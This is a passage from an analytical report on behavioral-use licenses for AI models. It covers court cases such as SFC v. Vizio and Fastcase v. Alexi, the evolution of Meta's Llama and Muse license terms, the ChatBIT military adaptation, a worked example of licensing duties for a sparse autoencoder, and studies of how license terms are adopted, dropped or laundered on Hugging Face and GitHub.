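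The Conservancy has so far won the argument that copyright law does not preempt its claim. A federal judge found that the promise to provide source code contained an extra element beyond the rights copyright protects. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that the state court also rejected preemption on December 29, 2023. These rulings are encouraging for behavioral-use licenses, because a promise not to harass people is no closer to an exclusive right of copyright than a promise to provide source code.

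In December 2025, Vizio won a narrower ruling that version 2 of the GPL doesn't require it to make sure a modified version of the software runs on the television. The court decided that the license does require source code that people can obtain, modify and use elsewhere (Today's General Counsel's *What the Vizio Ruling Means for Open Source*). In February 2026, the judge left for trial the question of whether buyers can enforce the license. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gave August 10, 2026, as the start date for the jury trial, but no outcome has been widely reported.

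A victory for the Conservancy would more clearly help people who receive restricted software than people harmed by it. The GPL's source code requirement is meant to benefit whoever receives the program. A harassment victim would have to show that the ban on harassment was also meant to benefit them, even though they never received the model or saw its license. Drafters could avoid this dispute by stating who may enforce each restriction.

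### Europe and the United Kingdom

Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about copyright in model weights under EU law. But the EU has a separate right for databases that took a substantial investment to build. The UK kept its own version after Brexit, while the United States has no similar right. The right covers investment in collecting and checking data, not in creating it, so it would protect a test set gathered from existing sources better than one the owner wrote from scratch.

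European law can also be more willing to enforce contractual restrictions. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU database law doesn't stop an owner from using a contract to restrict a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects. An American court might well refuse to enforce the same contract. For software, the Court of Justice favored users in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), holding that a license can't take away a licensee's right to study and test a program to work out the ideas behind it. A company that wanted to write its own version of a restricted evaluation tool could rely on this ruling.

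The UK differs on two further points. Its 1988 copyright act, as passed, treated the person who made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author. AI-written code might therefore have an owner, although it would still have to count as original. A 1999 act lets people outside a contract enforce one of its terms if the contract says they may or the term was meant to benefit them. A British drafter could therefore use a single sentence to give harassment victims a right to sue.

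### Disputes over AI licenses

Fastcase, a legal research company, sued Alexi in Washington, D.C., on November 26, 2025, over research-only license terms. Fastcase had licensed its database of court decisions to Alexi in 2021 for "internal research purposes", and the contract prohibited commercial and competing uses. At the time, Alexi used AI to find relevant passages and had human lawyers review the memos it prepared for clients. According to the law firm Proskauer, Fastcase alleges that Alexi later used the data to train and run a competing AI product, and showed customers the full text of decisions from the database.

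Alexi denies any breach. It says the agreement was never meant to keep the data out of its generative AI product, and that its use fits both the agreement and the companies' past dealings with each other. In December 2025 it asked the court to preserve its access while the case continued. Fastcase claims breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets, among other things, but not copyright infringement, since court decisions are in the public domain.

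The case between Fastcase and Alexi could show how a court interprets "internal research" when a company trains a model on licensed material and then sells the model's services. Many safety tools could raise the same question, for example if a laboratory runs a research-only classifier in its experiments and later uses the results to train a commercial product. But Fastcase and Alexi signed an agreement, so the court won't have to decide whether someone who only downloaded a file agreed to its license.

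In two disputes over public licenses in March 2026, enforcement came mainly through publicity. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn found out within hours by intercepting Cursor's network traffic, which contained Kimi's name. Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception.

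Kimi's license is the MIT license with one added condition, which a user quoted on Cursor's forum in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. A company must prominently display Kimi's name if its product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Some Moonshot employees complained online that Cursor had not asked them for a license, then deleted their posts, according to deepakness in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*. Moonshot then announced that Cursor had used the model through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company.

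Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was a mistake, and the company promised to name the base model next time. VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have met the attribution requirement at first, but there may have been no breach if the arrangement with Fireworks replaced the public license. Either way, pressure from a post with 2.6 million views led Cursor to publicly acknowledge Kimi within hours.

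Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, ran into similar trouble with Rakuten AI 3.0, which it promoted as a Japanese model of about 700 billion parameters. Developers found the name and dimensions of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, in its configuration file. The technology site KOCPC reported that Rakuten had removed DeepSeek's MIT license and added a separate notice file, which critics called "license laundering". The suggested citation on the model's page (Rakuten, 2026) lists Rakuten Group as the only author.

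Rakuten could have complied with the MIT license by leaving a short text file in place. If DeepSeek tried to enforce even this requirement, it would face the question of whether it owns a copyright in the weights.

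## The Llama licenses as a case

Meta's Llama licenses have imposed many more conditions on users than DeepSeek's MIT license, which requires little more than keeping the copyright and license notice. Meta has also rewritten its terms with nearly every release.

| Release | Main change in the terms |
|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Research only, for approved applicants |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Commercial use allowed, with a user threshold, an acceptable use policy and a ban on improving other language models |
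| Llama 3, April 2024 | Products must display "Built with Meta Llama 3", and names of derived models must begin with "Llama 3" |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Outputs may train other models, whose names must begin with "Llama" |
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | No rights to the multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Same exclusion, which now covers every model released |

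### From approved researchers to the general public

Meta gave the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies, but it couldn't recover the files.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) replaced the research license with general terms for the public. Under the best-known term, a company with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta may refuse. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) applies this threshold to a company's users in the month before that version came out, so a start-up that grows past 700 million later keeps its rights to that version. The clause therefore affects almost no one except a handful of very large competitors.

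Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to all users, who agree not to use the model "or allow others to" use it for the listed purposes. The list includes terrorism and the exploitation of children, but also whole fields of work, such as the military and critical infrastructure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's power grid. The policy forbids this however careful the company is, though the company may use Llama for work unrelated to running the grid.

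The license incorporates this policy by web address and doesn't specify whether users must follow the policy as it stood when they downloaded the model or as Meta later edits it. Under BUSL, by contrast, the terms of a published version stay fixed.

Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses barred people from using the models or their outputs to improve other language models. The *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, which also covers Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, allows this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". Anyone who distributes a safety classifier trained on examples generated by Llama 3.1 must therefore put Meta's brand at the start of its name, even if the classifier contains none of Meta's weights.

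Meta began excluding EU residents with the first Llama models that could process images. It had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, reported that the download pages on Hugging Face also blocked access from the EU. The same clause appeared in the policy for Llama 3.3, which confused a user because that model handles only text, as Meta's team confirmed (ptrdvn, in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*). Llama 4 models all process images, so Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* leaves EU residents without a license to any of them, except as end users of somebody else's product.

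Whether a researcher may study Llama 4's weights can therefore depend on where they live and who employs them, not on what they would do with the model. An interpretability researcher who lives in Amsterdam and works for a Dutch university has no license to study the weights. A neighbor employed by an American company may study them at work, according to Meta's FAQ, but not in their free time.

### Meta's licenses in late 2026

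Meta stopped relying on a single kind of license in 2026. In April it released Muse Spark as a proprietary model, which worried developers who had built projects on Llama (*Life After Llama*). In August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Amanda Brock, who heads the open technology group OpenUK, called this a true open source license without commercial restrictions, but noted that Meta had not released the training data or code (Saini, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026).

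A much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, followed on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes its Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms". Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists what they are:

- Products must display "Built with Muse".
- Companies that make more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate license.
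- Users must follow an acceptable use policy.
- The terms extend to outputs and derivatives, so it is unclear whether people can safely train other models on text from Muse Spark Open.

The license permits internal research. Lambert expects many users to ignore its other terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He adds that almost nobody complied with the similar display requirement for Llama.

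Meta keeps its strongest models, the Muse Wonder series, proprietary. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing the weights, so it isn't relying on the license alone to prevent misuse.

The older Llama models keep their own licenses, but Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B for download on its site and recommends Llama 3.3 70B instead. That is reasonable advice for someone building a chatbot, but a researcher whose sparse autoencoders were trained on Llama 3.1's activations still needs Llama 3.1 and has to get a copy elsewhere.

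### ChatBIT and the exception for American defense

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. The article described a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had trained the model on 100,000 military dialogue records to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions about military matters. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

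ChatBIT was not the only such project. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* describes researchers at a state aviation company who used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In one simulation, their method raised the scores for jamming strategies by about 25 to 31 percent. Other researchers studied using Llama for police work.

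ChatBIT was probably not much use to an army. The Jamestown Foundation thought it appeared powerful because it beat Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, on tests that compare a model's wording with reference answers. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean". Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University, described ChatBIT as a simple question-and-answer bot and noted that newer Chinese models were better than the Llama model it was built on (Mobile World Live). The episode is therefore stronger evidence that people ignored a restriction than that doing so caused harm.

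Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It is not certain which terms applied, because Reuters identified the model as Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA. The Jamestown Foundation's account has the same inconsistency. Llama 2 came with the public license and its policy, but if the researchers used a leaked copy of the original, they may never have accepted any agreement with Meta.

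Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper. According to Meta's FAQ, the company can't see what people put into a downloaded model or get out of it. If a military laboratory had kept such work secret, Meta would have had nothing to find.

Meta also had little it could do afterward. Under the Llama 3.2 license, Meta can terminate the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete the model. Disputes go to courts in California, whose orders a Chinese military institute is unlikely to obey. Meta announced no lawsuit. The Jamestown Foundation called the license restrictions "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcement as a challenge the following July.

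Three days after the Reuters report, Meta permitted the US military to use Llama in ways its policy forbids. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, announced that US defense and national security agencies and contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril could use Llama. Another contractor, Scale AI, was training Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. A Meta representative told Mobile World Live that agencies and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also get access. Several of the projects Clegg described were already under way, so Meta had probably planned the permission before the Reuters report.

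News outlets such as the Deccan Herald called this an exception to the acceptable use policy. Legally, it was as ordinary as the exception Crockford made for IBM. Meta kept the military ban in place for everyone else. It invites other researchers and government agencies whose use is prohibited to email a request, which it considers case by case.

A behavioral-use license therefore lets the owner decide who may do what it forbids. The owner of an attack-testing tool could ban offensive use in the public license and sell the same tool to a military hacking unit. Outside contributors could prevent this only if they had kept the copyright in their parts and had not allowed the owner to relicense them. Someone who contributes to a safety tool because its license forbids military use should check who can make exceptions.

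### A sparse autoencoder trained on Llama

Suppose a researcher at an American university runs web text through the text model Llama 3.2 3B, saves the activations from one layer and trains a sparse autoencoder on them. The researcher then trains a copy of the model to lie about one topic, to see which features change. The original model is also used to write a short label for each feature. The researcher publishes everything together.

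| Artifact | Duties that plausibly attach | What the text leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Modified model | License copy, notice file, "Built with Llama", name beginning with "Llama", use policy | How the policy applies to a deliberately planted flaw |
| Sparse autoencoder | Name beginning with "Llama" | Whether it is an "AI model" or a derivative work |
| Saved activations | Possibly none | Whether they are "outputs or results" |
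| Feature labels | None until someone trains a model on them | Whether that person has accepted the license |
| Training code | None, if the researcher wrote it | Very little |

The modified model is the easy case because it contains Meta's weights with some changes. Under the license, the researcher owns the changes and Meta keeps whatever rights it has in the rest. The use policy's ban on disinformation probably doesn't prohibit the experiment, because Meta's FAQ defines disinformation as false or misleading information that is intended to deceive or does deceive, and nobody in the laboratory is deceived. But the policy requires developers to disclose known dangers to end users, so the model's page should describe the planted lie.

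The sparse autoencoder is a harder case to settle. The naming rule applies to anyone who uses the "Llama Materials", which include the weights, "or any outputs or results" to train an AI model that they distribute. The researcher had to run Llama to collect the activations, so the rule applies if the autoencoder is an "AI model", whether or not activations count as outputs. The license doesn't define "AI model". The autoencoder is a trained neural network, but it can't answer a prompt or do anything useful without Llama.

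A cautious researcher might call the autoencoder "Llama-3.2-3B-SAE". But Meta licenses the Llama trademark only as far as the naming rule requires. If the autoencoder isn't an AI model, the researcher has to rely on the license's separate allowance for customary use of the name in describing Llama, though Meta would have little reason to object.

If the autoencoder were also a derivative work of Llama, the researcher would have to include the license and display "Built with Llama". Meta's FAQ gives some reason to think it isn't one. According to the FAQ, a model trained on text from Llama might not incorporate Llama, in which case only the naming requirement applies. An autoencoder also has its own weights, although it is fitted much more closely to the internal activations of one particular model. In practice, anyone using the autoencoder on new text needs a copy of Llama, and the license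 for that copy already includes the use policy.

Another researcher could download the saved activations and train a second autoencoder without ever running Llama. The naming rule would then apply only if activations, which users normally never see, are "outputs or results", a question that did not arise for the first autoencoder. It is also doubtful that the second researcher accepted the license. People accept it by clicking a button or by using or distributing the Llama Materials, which probably don't include a file of activations. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, even the terms for the modified model bind only people who accepted the license.

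The researcher may release their own training code under MIT if they haven't copied any of it from Meta, because the Llama license also covers the code Meta supplies for running and training Llama. They should put a separate license file beside each artifact, since a single MIT file for the whole repository would wrongly suggest that MIT covers the modified model.

The answers depend on the version of Llama. The Llama 3 license forbids using the model to improve "any other large language model", and a sparse autoencoder isn't a language model. But Meta's FAQ describes the ban as covering any AI model, "LLM or otherwise". The license would normally prevail over an FAQ, though a university lawyer might still advise using Llama 3.1. A researcher based in the EU would have no license to use Llama 4 for the experiment.

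### Whether Llama is open source

The Open Source Initiative objects to calling Llama open source because the user threshold and the exclusion of Europeans discriminate against groups, and the use policy forbids whole fields of endeavor. Meta disputes the definition. It told The Verge in October 2024 that there was no single definition of open source AI, and that older definitions of open source didn't capture the complexity of current models. That is a fair point about training data, but not about use restrictions, which are no more complex for a model than for a database.

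Clegg called Llama open source throughout his statement the following month. Meta is more careful in its FAQ. It answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" by saying that they have a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse, without saying yes or no.

### How regulators treat such terms

The "open source" label has legal consequences in the EU. The AI Act excuses developers of open source general-purpose models from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model exceeded that threshold, so it couldn't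 have qualified under any license.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which licenses qualify. A license must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission gave these examples of restrictions that forfeit the exemption:

- limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes
- forbidding distribution of the model or its components
- restricting use once a company passes a certain number of users
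- requiring a separate commercial license for specific uses

Llama's threshold of 700 million users is a clear example of the third. The revenue limit for Muse Spark Open probably fails too, since it requires larger companies to get a separate commercial license. Until the change date, BUSL's limit on production use would probably fail as well. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 license passes this part of the test.

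The Commission is more tolerant of safety terms than the Open Source Initiative is. It allows a license to require credit and to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and rest on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A narrow ban on making malware would probably qualify. Meta's ban on military use would be harder to defend as non-discriminatory because Meta waives it for some countries' armed forces.

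Few safety tools need the exemption, because a probe or a sparse autoencoder isn't a general-purpose model. The researcher who modified Llama probably doesn't need it either. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models. One option it discussed for restricting access to weights was to require government licenses for companies that receive them. The government could then review who gets a model and on what terms, so an exception like the one for Lockheed Martin would no longer be Meta's decision alone. The NTIA did not recommend licensing. It found too little evidence to justify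 restricting open weights at the time, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

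## What repository data show about adoption and compliance

Hugging Face hosts about two million models from many developers, and uploaders can enter a license on each model's page. Researchers have counted these entries to find out how many developers choose behavioral-use terms. They have also traced models into other people's software to see whether the license terms carry over.

License entries are easy to collect but often missing. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the license fields were empty. Any percentage calculated from these fields therefore depends on whether researchers counted all models or only those with a license entry.

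### What four developers wanted

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports half-hour interviews with four AI researchers and developers who had each released a project under a behavioral-use license in the previous two years. They wanted to share their work but worried about what others might do with it, which existing open source licenses didn't address. A roboticist, for example, wanted terms against harming people and property, because a robot can do physical damage.

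The interviewees also found licenses hard to write. One said licensing was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team didn't have. Another had left an existing license unmodified because users would struggle to tell versions apart. The interviewees liked the idea of a template, or a questionnaire that would produce a license "by ticking boxes".

These interviews help explain why the licenses appeal to some developers, but they can't show how common that view is, since nobody who had considered and rejected such a license took part. Some of the researchers, including Danish Contractor, had helped design the licenses.

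McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licenses and sorted them into 22 kinds. Almost all the licenses restricted discrimination, disinformation and illegal uses, but they differed on medicine and military work. BigCode's license for code-writing models banned making malware. The general BigScience license had no such clause, so the owner of an attack-testing tool who copied its text would have to rely on its general ban on illegal uses to prohibit malware.

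### How many models have behavioral terms

In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues counted 41,700 models under RAIL licenses on Hugging Face, or 24.0% of the 174,163 models that had any license. The share had been 1% in September 2022 and 10% in January 2023. Not all of these models reflect an independent choice of license, because the flow-down clause carries the restrictions over to adapted models. Image generators made up the largest group, which the researchers attributed to Stable Diffusion. By downloads, RAIL licenses ranked fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

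A year later the share was much lower. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models, of which only about 38% (almost 650,000) had a license. They reported behavioral-use licenses on 12.1% and open source licenses on 61.5%. These must be percentages of the licensed models, since 61.5% is more than the share of all models that had any license. About 78,000 models therefore had behavioral terms, less than 5% of all the models examined.

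Another 2025 audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives a higher figure, classing 19.0% of 605,367 license entries as machine-learning licenses in data collected up to April of that year. The two studies roughly agree on the share of ordinary open source licenses, so the gap probably comes from how they sorted the rest. Machine-learning licenses include Llama's terms as well as the RAIL family. McDuff and colleagues discuss Llama and Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, as examples of behavioral-use licensing, but it is unclear whether their 12.1% includes them. They counted Llama 2 separately in 2024, and if they did so again, Llama and Gemma models could account for much of the difference.

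Either way, the share of licensed models with behavioral terms has fallen since January 2024, because the number with those terms nearly doubled by the 2025 count while the number with any license almost quadrupled. If 19.0% is the better figure for 2025, the share is still down, since adding Llama 2 to the 2024 figure gives 26%. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as continuing to grow, which is true of the number of models but not of their share.

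One likely reason for the fall is that many popular newer models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, came with open source licenses. DeepSeek used behavioral terms for some earlier models but chose the MIT license for R1. When a popular base model has a permissive license, thousands of adapted versions may use the same license.

The nearest figures for 2026 come from a much smaller sample. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 models with the most downloads on January 11. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licenses and 17.8% had custom licenses with use restrictions. Another 3.4% were Gemma models, whose use policy is a separate document, so 21.2% had some acceptable use policy.

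| Date of data | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (McDuff and colleagues) | RAIL licenses, without Llama 2 | 174,163 licensed models | 24.0% |
| 2025 (McDuff and colleagues) | Behavioral-use licenses | Almost 650,000 licensed models | 12.1% |
| April 2025 (Jewitt and colleagues) | Machine-learning licenses | 605,367 license entries | 19.0% |
| January 2026 (Chae and colleagues) | Custom licenses with a use policy | 500 most-downloaded models | 17.8% |

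The last row covers only the 500 most popular models, 75 of which have no explicit license, so it doesn't show that the share recovered after 2025. It also doesn't count Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, as having a use policy. Alibaba publishes one for Qwen, but neither the model pages nor the licenses mention it. Counting it would nearly double the share, to about 40%. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy binds anyone, because most Qwen models are under Apache 2.0, which already permits every use.

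### Licenses that people made for themselves

After the interviews, the RAIL researchers built the license generator their interviewees had wanted. Users choose research-only, proprietary or open terms, then select the material to cover, such as a model, source code or an application. Every license includes ten use restrictions, and users can add any of fifteen more.

Between March 2024 and May 2025, people made 308 licenses with the generator, not counting obvious tests. Research-only licenses were the most popular. According to McDuff and colleagues, more than half of the licenses covered models, nearly half covered source code, and some covered both. Users chose the most restrictions for models and the fewest for source code. About half added to the standard set of clauses or otherwise customized their choices.

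The interest in source code matters because many AI safety tools are ordinary software. But people who visit a RAIL generator already want a RAIL, and some may never apply the license they generate. Few developers seem to use these terms for code. Of the 513,561 license entries in the GitHub repositories that Jewitt and colleagues scanned, 995 (0.2%) were machine-learning licenses and more than 90% were permissive.

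### When one model is built from another

License drift is the loss or replacement of license terms as people use a dataset or model in later works. For example, someone may adapt a model and upload the result under different terms.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the links between models on Hugging Face to build family trees. They compared 320,065 adapted models with their parents and found that 14.98%, or about 48,000, had a different license. They could order the twenty most common licenses so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier license to a later one, with Gemma's and Llama 3.1's terms at the start and several copyleft licenses near the end. Adapted models that dropped Gemma's license most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

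An adapted model usually contains its parent's weights, so a flow-down clause applies to it. A change from Gemma's terms to MIT is therefore fairly good evidence that somebody ignored the clause, unless Google gave permission or the uploader supplied the original terms in another file. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. But the general "openrail" label comes late in the researchers' ordering of licenses, which suggests that some developers instead add behavioral terms to models that had none.

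Ajibode and colleagues examined longer sequences of licenses across successive models and judged 34.8% of the license patterns incompatible. The most common problem was a change from noncommercial to commercial terms. Changes from an AI license with use restrictions to an ordinary license made up 19.3% of the problems. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict missing licenses from each model's configuration file and tags. Including those predictions raised the incompatible share only to 36.8%, so complete license data probably wouldn't show a much higher rate of conflict.

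### When a model goes into an application

To find out what happens outside Hugging Face, Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub for Python code that named any of 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They analyzed the code to exclude cases where the name appeared only in a comment, which left 136,375 repositories that loaded at least one of the models. They then used the scanner ScanCode to identify the licenses in each repository.

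Jewitt and colleagues examined 362,424 links between a model and a repository. They judged that in 35.5% of them the repository broke the model's license, nearly always because the repository's terms were permissive and the model's weren't. Of the links from models with a machine-learning license, only 0.4% led to a repository that also had one.

Take 1,000 links of that second kind, each between a model with a machine-learning license and a repository that loads it. Only four of the repositories have a machine-learning license and 996 don't. But the developers of those 996 repositories haven't necessarily broken the model's license, and the four that kept the label haven't necessarily obeyed it. Suppose the model is under the general BigScience license, and consider four things a developer might do:

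| What the developer does | License in the repository | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes code that downloads the model from its original page | MIT | Probably no breach, since the repository contains no copy of the model |
| Publishes modified weights with no mention of the model's terms | MIT | Breaks the flow-down clause |
| Runs the model as a public service and puts the restrictions in the service's terms | MIT | Probably complies |
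| Uses the model to harass someone | BigScience license | Forbidden, although the label is right |

An audit of license labels would count the first three developers as having dropped the license and the fourth as having kept it. The first case is probably common, because the researchers found the repositories by searching for code that loads a model from Hugging Face. A developer in that case owns the application's code and may license it under MIT. Anyone who runs the code then downloads the model from its original page, where the model's license still applies.

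Jewitt and colleagues recognize that an application's code can have a different license from the model, but they think the developer should still include the model's terms. ScanCode can detect several licenses in one repository, so it could have found those terms in a separate file. The 0.4% therefore shows that developers rarely include them. Someone who reads only the repository usually will not learn that the model has use restrictions.

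The 35.5% figure also depends heavily on how Jewitt and colleagues judged links from machine-learning licenses to permissive ones, which made up 84.9% of the violations they counted. Without those violations, the rate would be about 5%. The researchers also applied two older sets of rules, written mainly for ordinary software, to the same data. Under the rules from the European Commission's licensing tool, 3.2% of links had conflicts. Under those from an earlier academic study, 1.1% did.

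The researchers' criticism that the older rules overlook restrictions on use is fair, but the law is least clear on these links. If loading a model doesn't oblige a developer to copy its license, a figure much closer to 5% than to 35.5% is more appropriate.

### Chains with no license at the start

Two 2026 audits by members of the same research group began with the training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared license. The researchers use "license laundering" to describe cases where a work with no declared license acquires a definite one further along the chain, or where one kind of license replaces another.

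The main example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meaning. It is labeled Apache 2.0, and 1,656 of the GitHub applications use it. Its page lists 21 training datasets, of which nine have no license and three have terms that require derivatives to stay under the same license. Whether a trained model counts as a derivative of its data is unsettled, so the Apache label may be valid, but a developer who sees only that label has no reason to check the datasets' terms.

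The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a definite license. Adding clear licenses to a few popular datasets could therefore fix many licensing chains, if the owners have the rights to grant them.

Jewitt and colleagues found that 4.2% of machine-learning licenses carried over from model to application, while 77.9% were replaced by permissive terms. The 4.2% is ten times the earlier figure, but the samples differ. This sample includes only chains with a known license at every step, and a model with ten listed datasets can appear in ten chains. Of the 321 StarCoder applications with a known license, 314 had dropped the behavioral terms that BigCode set for the model.

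Copyleft licenses survived the same step more often, in 39.0% of cases, although RAIL's flow-down clause works in a similar way. The researchers point out that programmers have decades of experience with copyleft licenses and software tools that help them comply. Some of the difference may also be coincidence, since a developer can choose the GPL for an application without looking at the model's license.

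Permissive terms don't spread reliably either, though they require much less. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked works labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD for the license text and a copyright notice.

| Labeled permissive | Number checked | Full license text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
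| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a popular dataset of human judgments about which model answers are more helpful or less harmful, is labeled MIT but lacks the full license text. Fifteen of the best-known organizations on Hugging Face did no better than everyone else: only 7 of their 462 works included both the license text and a notice. The site's design probably contributes, because uploaders can pick a license in the page's settings without adding a file, while GitHub users are used to a separate license file.

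When the license file is missing, a careful user has no notice to pass on. This is a more practical problem than the risk of a lawsuit. A missing file doesn't mean the owner would object to reuse, and Anthropic would have a hard time suing someone for relying on the MIT label it chose.

Even when a model did have both parts, only 121 of 2,104 linked applications, or 5.75%, kept its copyright notice. Many of these applications probably load the model without distributing it, so they may not need the notice. Still, developers leave out a short copyright notice almost as often as they leave out a behavioral-use license's list of forbidden uses. Leaving out RAIL terms therefore doesn't show that developers object to the restrictions, since many may never look at a model's license.

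### Why compatibility is hard to judge

Few of these studies asked developers whether the supposed conflicts were real. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It covers 12,180 GitHub repositories and the 3,988 language models they used. An automated comparison of license terms found at least one conflict in 52% of the supply chains. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to the projects' developers, who confirmed 11 and had fixed 8. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI licenses such as Llama 2's.

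The other 49 reports may have been wrong, or the developers may not have answered yet. Some of the automated findings look too strict. The method counts an MIT project that depends on Apache 2.0 software as a conflict because the two licenses differ on patents and notices, although developers routinely combine them.

Wang and colleagues also read discussions about licenses on GitHub and Hugging Face. Questions about what a license allows made up 21.1% of the discussions about language models and 3.6% of those about ordinary software. Half of the language model discussions were still open when they were collected, compared with 12% for software. A researcher who asks on a model's page whether an experiment is allowed may well get no answer.

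Lawyers find these questions hard too. *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer* (Wintersgill, Stalnaker and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 30 lawyers and compliance specialists in the United States, and interviews with 16 of them, about open source licenses. Many respondents described license terms that don't match legal concepts and have rarely come before a court, so they rely on FAQs, mailing lists and the customs of the open source community. One interviewee tells clients how to follow community practice because "the letter of the law is too vague" to advise on.

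One disputed word is "distribution", which matters a great deal for the links between models and applications. A lawyer at a large firm took the view that a company isn't distributing a separate GPL component if it distributes only its own program, which calls the component while running. By the same reasoning, an application that downloads a model when it starts doesn't distribute the model. Other specialists may disagree, and an automated rule has to apply one answer to every case.

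Of the 30 respondents, 21 used software to check licenses. They found it good at identifying components but much less useful for deciding whether a company had complied, since it doesn't detect how the company uses the code. One complained that the output is "information but not answers." Behavioral-use licenses make compliance harder to judge, because it also depends on what people do with the finished product.

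The survey also helps explain why violations are common and lawsuits rare. Several respondents said that companies ignore many license terms, sometimes knowingly, and that volunteers and nonprofits do most of the enforcement with limited resources. Disputes usually end with an apology and a correction. One lawyer called public shaming "a very effective strategy" because technology companies compete for engineers who care about open source. Those engineers might also shun a company that stripped the restrictions from a safety tool, but there is little sign so far that they value behavioral-use licenses as much as open source.

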